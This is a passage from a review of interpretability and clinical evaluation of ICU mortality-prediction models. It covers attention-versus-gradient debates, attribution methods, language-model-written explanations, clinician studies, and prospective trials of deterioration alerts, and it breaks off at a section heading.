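Attention weights are computed as part of the prediction, so they are easy to show to doctors without first testing whether they explain it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for treating the weights as an explanation: they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested LSTMs on text tasks, two of which used MIMIC-III discharge summaries to recognize diabetes and to distinguish chronic from acute anemia.

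For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient. The average correlation was between 0.38 and 0.47 on the medical tasks. A correlation of 0.4 means the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. They suspect that recurrence causes the difference, because the hidden state at one word also contains information from the others.

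For the second condition, they shuffled the weights and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. The three-hour example from the description of DeepSOFA shows how this can happen, since hours with log-odds of −3, −1 and −2 give the same risk under all three sets of weights.

| Attention weights | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Predicted risk |
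|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Alternative A | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Alternative B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 17% |

A heatmap would show hour 3 as the most important hour under alternative A and as irrelevant under alternative B. Patients with diabetes were an exception in the experiments. Changing the weights did change the prediction for them, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

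*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) applies the same approach to predicting death within a year from MIMIC-III notes. Attention raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, but the attention weights correlated with the gradients at only 0.33 to 0.35. When the researchers trained the network with fixed weights taken from a logistic regression, the AUROC was 0.82, even though these weights could highlight quite different words than the learned weights did. The logistic regression alone also reached 0.82.

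Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that this standard is too strict. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so we learn little about how it works by swapping in weights that it would never produce. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. In the example above, the network did produce the original weights, even if other weights would also have given 17%.

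"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests. The first gives every word the same attention weight. If the network performs as well as before, its attention weights can't explain much about its predictions. Equal weights made almost no difference on two tasks with news text, but they lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anemia task.

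The second test retrains the network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary between training runs. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to show the weights to a doctor, since another training run would have produced different ones.

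The third test gives the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights, so the LSTM's attention had evidently found useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete network to make similar predictions with different attention. In the simpler network, its weights were much less useful than the original weights for diabetes (0.503) but as good for anemia (0.932 against 0.931). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also trained such networks on the two medical tasks, but could not get different attention this way in question answering.

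The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and neither paper supports reading a dark square in a heatmap as the reason for a prediction. Both papers used text, and heatmaps of ICU hours are probably harder to interpret because the hidden states of neighboring hours are usually very similar. Attention could therefore shift from one hour to the next with little effect on the prediction.

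The equal-weights test is also relevant to Zheng and colleagues' model. Attention barely improved that model's accuracy, so it can hardly be the main reason for a prediction. In Meng and colleagues' test on ICU data, attention weights were better than a random ranking but worse than integrated gradients. Developers who want to show a heatmap of hours should at least test the model with equal weights and compare the heatmaps from several training runs.

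### Newer methods, and how the choice of test ranks them

Jang and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on a GRU trained to predict death in MIMIC-III. Their own method, TIMING, is a form of integrated gradients. The standard version shrinks all of a patient's values toward zero together, which produces unrealistic records. TIMING leaves random stretches of the record intact while it shrinks the rest. The table shows the results of two removal tests for seven of the methods.

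| Method | Top 20% removed together | Top 50 removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| Dynamask | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| GradSHAP | 0.006 | 0.327 |
| TIMING | 0.004 | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.142 |

Higher is better in both columns. ContraLSP came second of the 14 methods in the first test and last in the second. Jang and colleagues attribute such reversals to positive and negative contributions canceling out, and their argument is sound. But they designed both the second test and the method that won it. They also warn that a method could be designed to inflate its score by alternating inputs that raise and lower the risk.

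The scores also depend on what replaces the removed inputs. When 10% of the inputs were replaced with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.549 and GradSHAP at 0.522. When they were replaced with averages, TIMING and GradSHAP tied at 0.250, and integrated gradients scored 0.243.

Jang and colleagues' plausibility check shows how easily people can justify an explanation afterward. For some survivors, TIMING linked low blood pressure to survival. The researchers consider this consistent with medical knowledge and cite research on lowering high blood pressure. But low blood pressure in an ICU is usually a sign of danger, and it raises the SOFA score. The attribution may be faithful to the network, but the medical argument for it doesn't fit these patients.

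Yeo and colleagues scored faithfulness and plausibility separately, which few studies do. They used 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, and five networks that predicted death, readmission and long stays. Their method, TI-SAE, trains a second network to describe the predicting network's internal activity as a combination of recurring patterns, each with its own variables and time windows. One pattern might be shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure.

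In the next table, faithfulness is the average change in the prediction as the top-ranked measurements are replaced with the patient's nearest other values. Plausibility is an AUROC for how well the ranking identifies measurements that count as severe under SOFA. Both are averaged over the three outcomes, and the table covers two of the five networks.

| Method | Faithfulness, pretrained transformer | Plausibility, pretrained transformer | Faithfulness, STraTS | Plausibility, STraTS |
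|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.076 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| WinIT | 0.030 | 0.611 | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| Attention | 0.019 | 0.539 | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.502 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

WinIT gave the most plausible rankings on both networks but was not the most faithful on either. A doctor who chose the most sensible-looking explanation would therefore not have chosen the one that best reflected how the model worked. TI-SAE was the most faithful on four of the five networks but did poorly on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to how STraTS mixes information from different variables.

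For predictions of death alone, on one MIMIC-III network, TI-SAE scored 0.149 for faithfulness, attention 0.100 and integrated gradients 0.086. In Meng and colleagues' study, which used a different network and a different test, integrated gradients did better than attention. Removing TI-SAE's time windows hardly affected its faithfulness but made the patterns much harder to read.

### Explanations written by language models

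*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (August 2026) is a small feasibility study of two ways of using a language model to write the explanation. The researchers trained XGBoost on a public sample of eICU with 2,353 stays, 8.1% of which ended in death. The model's AUROC was 0.855 (95% CI 0.796 to 0.906) on 471 test stays.

Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, then explained the predicted risk for 38 of the test patients. One version did this in a single step, and the other in four: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible causes, and writing the explanation. Both versions received the patient's first-day data and XGBoost's predicted risk but not the SHAP values, so they had no direct information about what XGBoost had relied on.

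The researchers searched the explanations for words such as "survived" and excluded one that gave away the outcome. They had SHAP values for only 14 of the remaining patients. They scored those 14 explanations with automated measures, without involving clinicians. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Single step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP's top three variables | 0.171 (0.075–0.279) | 0.077 (0.018–0.143) |
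| Direction matches the predicted risk | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 (0.071–0.238) | 0.762 (0.571–0.929) |
| Use of the patient's own values | 0.143 (0.029–0.300) | 0.236 (0.093–0.407) |
| Plausibility | 0.671 (0.571–0.764) | 0.700 (0.557–0.843) |

The overlap is the number of variables the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct variables across both. If an explanation names three variables and only one of them is in SHAP's top three, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The average overlap was below 0.2 in both versions, and half of the single-step explanations shared no variable with SHAP. The explanations were mostly reasonable as accounts of why such a patient might die, but they poorly reflected why XGBoost gave that risk.

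The four-step version cited guidelines far more often, as expected, since one of its steps covers guidelines. With 14 patients, the other differences are too uncertain to rank the two designs. The data were also sparse, with no usable lactate value for 81.5% of the test patients and no mean arterial pressure for 84.7%. The study shows that researchers can build such a system and check it against SHAP, but it can't show whether the explanations help doctors or how a much stronger current model would perform.

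Yeo and colleagues supplied the attributions to the language model, which should help. A second language model compared explanations based on TI-SAE with ones based on integrated gradients for 50 patients. It rated TI-SAE higher for clinical reasoning in 33 cases and integrated gradients higher in 15. For faithfulness, it rated TI-SAE higher in 15 cases and integrated gradients higher in 11, with 24 ties. Majority votes of four clinicians also favored TI-SAE for reasoning but were almost tied on faithfulness.

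Much of TI-SAE's advantage came from the names of its patterns, which a language model had also written. Without those names, its explanations were no longer clearly better. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source. Giving the model a deliberately false ranking would be one way to test this. If its explanation stayed the same, it couldn't be based on what the network used.

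## Interviews and experiments with clinicians

An explanation can match a model's calculation exactly and still be useless to the doctor who reads it. Some researchers have asked clinicians what they want from an explanation, and others have measured how explanations change clinicians' decisions. What clinicians say they want doesn't match the measured effects very well.

### What clinicians ask for

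For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six ICU clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers asked the ICU clinicians to imagine getting an alarm from a model that predicted an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected in one of their patients.

The clinicians wanted explanations largely so they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which measurements had led to a prediction so they could compare it with their own judgment. In the ICU, they also wanted to see what had changed in the patient's condition. They would accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they knew why, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was. Some suggested that the model should report only highly certain predictions, since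 many clinicians were worried about too many alarms.

Explanations that show similar past patients are popular among researchers but did not appeal to clinicians working under time pressure. A feature ranking can also waste their time, for example by putting age at the top of the list when they would respond in the same way whatever the patient's age.

All 10 clinicians said that their continued use of a model would depend on whether its predictions kept matching what they saw in their own patients. This is a weak test of a mortality model. If a model predicts 10 deaths among a doctor's 100 patients and 8 die, the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample of clinicians was also small, and most of them already knew about machine-learning research.

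In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) held three focus groups to show explanations of predicted deaths to 21 nurses and doctors who worked in pediatric intensive care in Pittsburgh. The model was a random forest with 146 inputs that predicted in-hospital death 24 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.94. This figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the data for survivors ran up to their discharge, when they were well enough to leave. Barda and colleagues explained the predictions with SHAP and tried five display designs.

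All the participants preferred displays that took little effort to read, with risks shown as percentages instead of odds, and related inputs combined into one bar. Their other preferences depended on their jobs. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display that alerted them to changes and helped them justify calling a doctor. Doctors wanted to explore the data and decide which patients to see first. Some participants found force plots, a type of chart, confusing, so the final design used a plain bar chart sorted by size.

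The participants relied heavily on the information shown alongside the explanation. They used charts of the raw measurements to look for errors, and they wanted to see the average risk, because a prediction of 40% is more alarming if the average is 2%. They also wanted to know about treatment. A low coma score may raise the predicted risk, but it means little if the patient is sedated and paralyzed, and a doctor who sees both the score and the treatment can discount the prediction.

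Barda and colleagues regard the feedback from their focus groups as preliminary support for SHAP displays. But the participants also wanted to know how to lower a patient's risk, which SHAP can't show. They only gave opinions on the display and didn't use it to make decisions.

### Prescribing with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured doctors' prescribing decisions. They gave 86 ICU doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer, the first four for practice. For each case, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour.

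The cases came from a pool of 24 patients in MIMIC-III. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

- the patient's data alone;
- the data plus the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data plus a dose recommended by the AI Clinician, a system trained on 17,083 patients with sepsis;
- the data, the recommended dose and an explanation.

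Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how far the extra information moved the average dose.

| Information added | Shift in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Showing doctors what other doctors had prescribed shifted their doses by a similar amount. Only the shifts with AI advice were statistically significant, but because the shifts were similar in size and varied widely between patients, this doesn't establish that AI advice is more persuasive. The experiment also couldn't show whether the changes improved care, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

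The type of explanation may be part of the reason. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, which showed why the patient belonged to the group but not why the dose suited that group. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommended dose alone may already have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go.

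After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that clinicians' own reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. If they are right, the interviews in Toronto and Pittsburgh show what clinicians would like to see but are poor evidence of what would change their decisions. The same doubt applies to studies in which clinicians only rate explanations, such as Yeo and colleagues' test with four clinicians.

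*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested doctors in more realistic conditions, using six simulated ICU cases and recording their doses before and after they saw the AI's advice. They changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some of the advice was deliberately unsafe. Doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept the unsafe advice.

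### Whether explanations expose a biased model

Developers often defend explanations as a safeguard, because a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on bad reasons can reject it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

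Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half the participants also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

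Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without explanation (95% CI) | With explanation (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model caused a loss of 11.3 points, far more than the standard model's gain. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out that heatmaps help somewhat, but even the top of that interval would not make up the full loss.

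Lack of training may have contributed. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't expect bias may not recognize a heatmap over the bones as a sign of it.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that explanations add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding an explanation was not statistically significant.

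An experiment that gives clinicians only correct advice can make explanations look more useful than they are. If an explanation simply makes people more willing to agree, it will raise accuracy in such a test but lower it when the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its experiment included only correct advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

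### How far this applies to predictions of death

Neither Nagendran and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues tested predictions of death. The prescribing experiment is closer in setting, since it involved ICU doctors, ICU data and a short list of important variables. But a doctor can follow a recommended dose directly, whereas a 32% risk of death doesn't correspond to a particular action. Predicted risks might influence doctors less than recommended doses do, or affect different decisions, such as when to call a senior colleague or talk to the family.

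The diagnosis experiment had correct answers, as a test of mortality predictions would. But its participants worked mainly on ordinary wards, and it used heatmaps, which are harder to interpret than named variables. A SHAP chart would have shown "age" directly instead of highlighting thin bones.

Naming the variable might not be enough to reveal the bias. For example, if a mortality model gives too much weight to age, its chart might show that being 82 added 15 percentage points to a patient's risk. Older patients do die more often, so this looks reasonable, and few doctors could say whether it should have been 5 points instead. A named variable helps most when it clearly should not matter, such as a scratched cornea, or when its value is wrong. Neither experiment tested whether explanations help doctors catch a wrong input, such as a coma score taken under sedation, although Barda and colleagues'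 participants wanted to use them that way.

### How well clinicians predict death themselves

Most studies of mortality models compare them with severity scores, but a useful tool has to improve on the judgement of the doctor at the bedside. Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 observational studies that compared doctors' predictions with those of a score or model. In the seven studies whose results they could combine into an ROC curve, the area under the curve was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for the scores.

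They also calculated a diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

Diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The diagnostic odds ratio, for which 1 is no better than chance, was 12.43 for doctors and 2.25 for the scores. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of about 78% would have the same ratio as the doctors, and one with 60% for both would have the same ratio as the scores.

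The doctors' real advantage is probably smaller. An area of 0.63 is poor for a severity score, since APACHE II had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 in several of the earlier studies. When Sinuff and colleagues used all 12 studies, the doctors' odds ratio was 1.92 times that of the scores (95% CI 1.19 to 3.08), compared with 5.5 times in the seven-study group. They rated both the doctors and the scores as moderately accurate and concluded that predictions in the first 24 hours are of limited use for clinical decisions.

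*PREMIUMS*, a more recent study from Ghent in Belgium (Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues, 2022), asked ICU doctors and nurses to estimate patients' risk of death within 24 hours of admission. Over the study's 12 weeks, 602 patients were admitted. The researchers compared the estimates with three severity scores and with a machine learning model, a random forest trained on 15,000 patients from the same hospital.

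| Source of prediction | AUROC, death in the ICU | AUROC, in-hospital death |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| APACHE II | 0.864 | 0.768 |
| SAPS II | 0.840 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.812 | 0.768 |
| SOFA | 0.739 | 0.633 |

For in-hospital death, the Ghent staff's AUROC was about 0.24 higher than SOFA's, while DeepSOFA's was 0.05 to 0.08 higher on average. A network can clearly beat SOFA and still rank patients less well than the staff caring for them. The patients and methods differed, though, so these figures don't show that the Ghent staff would have outperformed DeepSOFA. The random forest is only one model, and a network that used the hourly record might have done better.

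In a related analysis of 162 surgical patients at the same hospital, doctors predicted in-hospital death with a higher AUROC than nurses (0.913 against 0.834), but the difference was not statistically significant. Staff with more than 20 years of experience predicted death no better than those with less than five.

Staff have an advantage partly because they have information that the scores lack, such as how the patient looks and what the family wants. They may also predict better because they influence the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues (2009) describe reports from the Level of Care Study, in which doctors' forecasts of death strongly predicted whether staff later withdrew mechanical ventilation. Such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, but a score can't affect the outcome if nobody at the bedside sees it.

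The staff's predictions were not well calibrated. In Ghent they predicted an average in-hospital mortality of 19.9%, but only 14.1% of the patients died (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.71). *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* (2018) cites a French study in which ICU doctors also overestimated mortality, both for patients they admitted and for those they turned away. In *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* (2023), 17 doctors estimated the chance of survival in four cardiac arrest cases and were off by a factor of up to three.

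A well-calibrated model might help doctors most by correcting their estimates of a patient's risk of death, even if it ranks patients by risk no better than they do. This would require recalibrating the model to local patients, which many developers of neural networks have skipped. A network that overestimates risk would reinforce the staff's pessimism.

### Validation or explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known case against relying on explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to build trust, make a model's decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people expect explanations to do. They consider thorough internal and external validation a more direct way to reach these goals, and they warn against making explanations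 a requirement for clinical use.

This dispute matters in practice because regulators have begun to ask for explanations. Malcom and Smith note that US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) also oppose requiring explanations of black boxes, because a second model produces the explanation while the black box still makes the decision. They say this gives users "ersatz understanding", a false sense that they understand the black box better (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

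Jabbour and colleagues' experiment supports this side, since explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. The failure of Pardo and colleagues' Boston network in Amsterdam also supports it, because a test on local patients showed the problem at once, while a doctor reading a sensible list of variables for one patient might never have noticed it.

Validation on past patients can miss errors that people can see in a readable model. The pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk could have achieved a good AUROC in any hospital that treated patients with asthma the same way, which would have made the mistake seem correct.

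Rudin recommends models that are interpretable by construction, which avoid part of this dispute. Hospitals can validate these models as thoroughly as others, so for first-day scores they don't have to choose between interpretability and thorough validation. The dispute matters more for networks that use long records or clinical notes.

Explanations may suit developers better than bedside staff. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends using explanations of a whole model to look for systematic bias, such as an unexpectedly large influence of race or length of stay. It also suggests comparing the main variables behind correct and incorrect predictions, but warns that the two sets may overlap. Developers have time to make these checks across thousands of patients, whereas a doctor sees one explanation at a time.

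Validation shows how a model performs on average, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient, such as one whose coma score is low because of sedation. An explanation could help with that if it is faithful and the doctor has time to check it. Few ICU models have yet had the external validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want in place of explanations. The ICU doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment seemed to want stronger evidence than external validation. When asked what would matter for their use of an AI system, they rated evidence from randomized trials at 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence at 3.01.

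## Prospective studies and the effect of predictions on care

Almost all the evidence on neural networks that predict ICU deaths comes from old records. A prospective study runs a model on patients who are still in the hospital, and it can test whether patients do better when staff see the predictions, which can't be learned from old records. Developers usually test this in stages because the best studies are slow and expensive.

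### From silent running to a randomized trial

In the first stage, called silent running, the hospital's computer calculates predictions from live data, but nobody treating the patients sees them. This reveals practical faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a research database may list a blood test under the time when a nurse drew the sample, although the result reached the computer an hour later. During that hour, the live model has to predict without the result.

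A silent run also shows how many alarms staff would get per shift. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they don't affect who dies, so a calibration plot shows how closely the predicted risks match death rates under usual care.

Developers can use this stage to adjust the alarms. The American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health did something similar with the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial machine-learning score for patients on ordinary wards. A committee at its main hospital checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review). The committee found the alerts too sensitive and chose three levels, with a red alert for scores of 60 or higher. It also decided to alert the rapid response team, which assesses patients who suddenly get worse, instead of the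 patient's own doctor or nurse.

In the next stage, staff see the predictions, and researchers compare mortality before and after their introduction. This design is inexpensive, but mortality can fall for other reasons. In Brazil, for example, mortality fell relative to SAPS 3 predictions over ten years. A hospital that had introduced an alert system in that time could easily have credited the system with the whole improvement.

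A comparison group helps separate the effect of alerts from other changes in mortality. Suppose mortality falls from 3.0% to 2.4% on wards with alerts and from 3.0% to 2.7% on similar wards without them. Comparing mortality only before and after the alerts would suggest that they reduced it by 0.6 percentage points, but half of that drop also occurred on the other wards. Researchers can also run the model for the comparison group without showing staff the alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards in New York, in which the algorithm generated alerts for two groups but staff received them for only one. Researchers could then compare flagged patients in both groups. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

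Only randomization deals with unmeasured differences between groups. Randomizing individual patients is awkward, since a doctor who learns from the alerts may also treat patients in the control group differently. Many researchers therefore use cluster-randomized trials, in which they randomize whole wards or hospitals.

These trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. Cluster trials need more, because patients in one unit share staff and habits, so each extra patient adds less information:

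Multiplier = 1 + (patients per unit − 1) × correlation within units

With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, and the trial needs roughly 80,000 patients.

### How far the ICU models have come

In 2019, DeepSOFA's developers planned to connect the model to electronic health records so that it could run automatically in real time, according to the University of Florida's *Rashidi and researchers manuscript published in Scientific Reports* (2019). Six years later, the group published a successor, APRICOT-M, a state-space model that, like DeepSOFA's recurrent network, carries a summary of the patient's stay forward in time. The group trained it on more than 140,000 ICU admissions from 55 hospitals, according to the University of Florida's *UF BME and COM researchers publish innovative ICU prediction model* (2025).

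APRICOT-M predicts deterioration and the need for treatment up to four hours ahead. These predictions are easier to act on than a risk of death in hospital, because a doctor who expects a patient to need a ventilator soon can prepare for it. The model matched or outperformed existing models, and physicians at the university's hospital who reviewed its alerts found them timely and actionable. Such a review tests more than accuracy on old records, but it doesn't show whether the alerts would change how doctors treat patients. It also can't count the patients for whom the model should have raised an alert but didn't.

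The university is also running a study of an "intelligent ICU", which concerns visual signs that nurses record only occasionally, such as facial expressions, posture and movement. DecenTrialz's *Pervasive Sensing and AI in Intelligent ICU*, a copy of the registry entry, listed the study in June 2025 as recruiting 400 participants at one site over 288 weeks. That number of participants is far too small to test an effect on survival. Even if half were controls and 10% of the controls died, mortality in the other half would have to fall to about 3% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

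None of the studies of interpretable networks described in earlier sections was a randomized trial, and none measured whether patients lived longer when staff saw the predictions. Zheng and colleagues (2025) end their paper by calling for prospective trials. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write that hospitals have adopted few intensive care prognostic models in general, and that there is little evidence that such models improve outcomes.

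### Early-warning systems on ordinary wards

The closest evidence comes from early-warning systems for patients outside the ICU, which alert staff when they predict that a patient will deteriorate, die or need intensive care.

After a pilot, RWJBarnabas introduced the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals. The index, which a computer recalculates every 15 minutes, uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Nahass and colleagues evaluated its introduction in 23,132 high-risk patients and published the results in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to the ICU did not increase significantly.

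A fall of 4.5 percentage points would mean one death avoided for every 22 high-risk patients, which is a remarkably large effect for an alert. Part of the fall was probably due to the later patients, who seem to have been somewhat less ill. The raw percentages imply that the odds of death fell by 24%, but the fall was 18% after adjustment for risk.

The adjustment may also have missed a change in how often nurses measured vital signs. If training led them to measure more often, more patients with a brief abnormality could have reached the high-risk category, which would lower the group's death rate without preventing any deaths. The hospitals also trained their staff and changed how they organized the response. The researchers credit the combination of these changes and the algorithm, and one senior author attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm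 itself.

CHARTwatch, developed at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, monitors patients on the general internal medicine ward and sorts them into three risk groups. It sent its predictions to doctors and charge nurses by text message and email, three times a day at first and every hour from January 2021, according to Future Medicine's *AI-Powered Tool Reduces Hospital Death Risk by 26%, Study Reveals*. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after the hospital introduced the tool.

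The evaluation by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) was controlled but not randomized, and the new system was live during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed both the patients and their care. Global News (2024) reports that the 26% reduction was in non-palliative deaths, which exclude patients receiving palliative care. Suppose 100 such deaths would have occurred without the tool. If its alerts led doctors to start palliative care for 26 of those patients before they died, the count would fall by 26% with no lives saved. Earlier palliative care may be good for a dying patient, but a count of all deaths would be needed to separate that benefit from improved survival.

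*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* also studied the Epic Deterioration Index, in four internal medicine units at one hospital between January 2021 and November 2022. It used regression discontinuity, comparing patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the first triggers alerts, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alerts. This method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold.

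The outcome combined calls to the rapid response team, transfers to the ICU, and cardiac or respiratory arrests. It was 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold than just below it (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

At RWJBarnabas, the same index led to more calls to the rapid response team, which the hospitals saw as part of the benefit. In this study, fewer emergencies of any kind, including such calls, counted as success. The difference is probably because alerts at RWJBarnabas went straight to the rapid response team, while here they prompted the ward's own nurses and doctors to confer. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of team calls whether an alert system works unless they know what staff were supposed to do when an alert came.

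Randomized trials have had mixed results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* assigned 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis to have their alerts either sent to the rapid response team or hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% went to the ICU, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. With about 285 patients in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be around 6 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a useful effect.

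*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2024), a cluster-randomized trial of a system called CONCERN, provides the best evidence. CONCERN mainly analyzes how nurses document their work, rather than abnormal measurements, on the reasoning that nurses who are worried about a patient check and write more often. It deliberately uses the information in testing patterns, which ICU networks often learn unintentionally.

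The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research. After adjustment, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the system, and the risk of an unplanned transfer to the ICU was about 25% higher.

More transfers alongside fewer deaths suggest that some patients survived because they reached intensive care in time. This result is less relevant to patients already in the ICU. A ward nurse may see a patient only every few hours, so an alert can lead to a specialist's visit, closer monitoring and an ICU bed. A patient in the ICU already has all of these, and the staff are more likely to know already that the risk of death is rising. These studies also compared alerts with no alerts, so they can't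 show whether explaining the predictions had any added benefit.

### How predictions change the outcomes they predict

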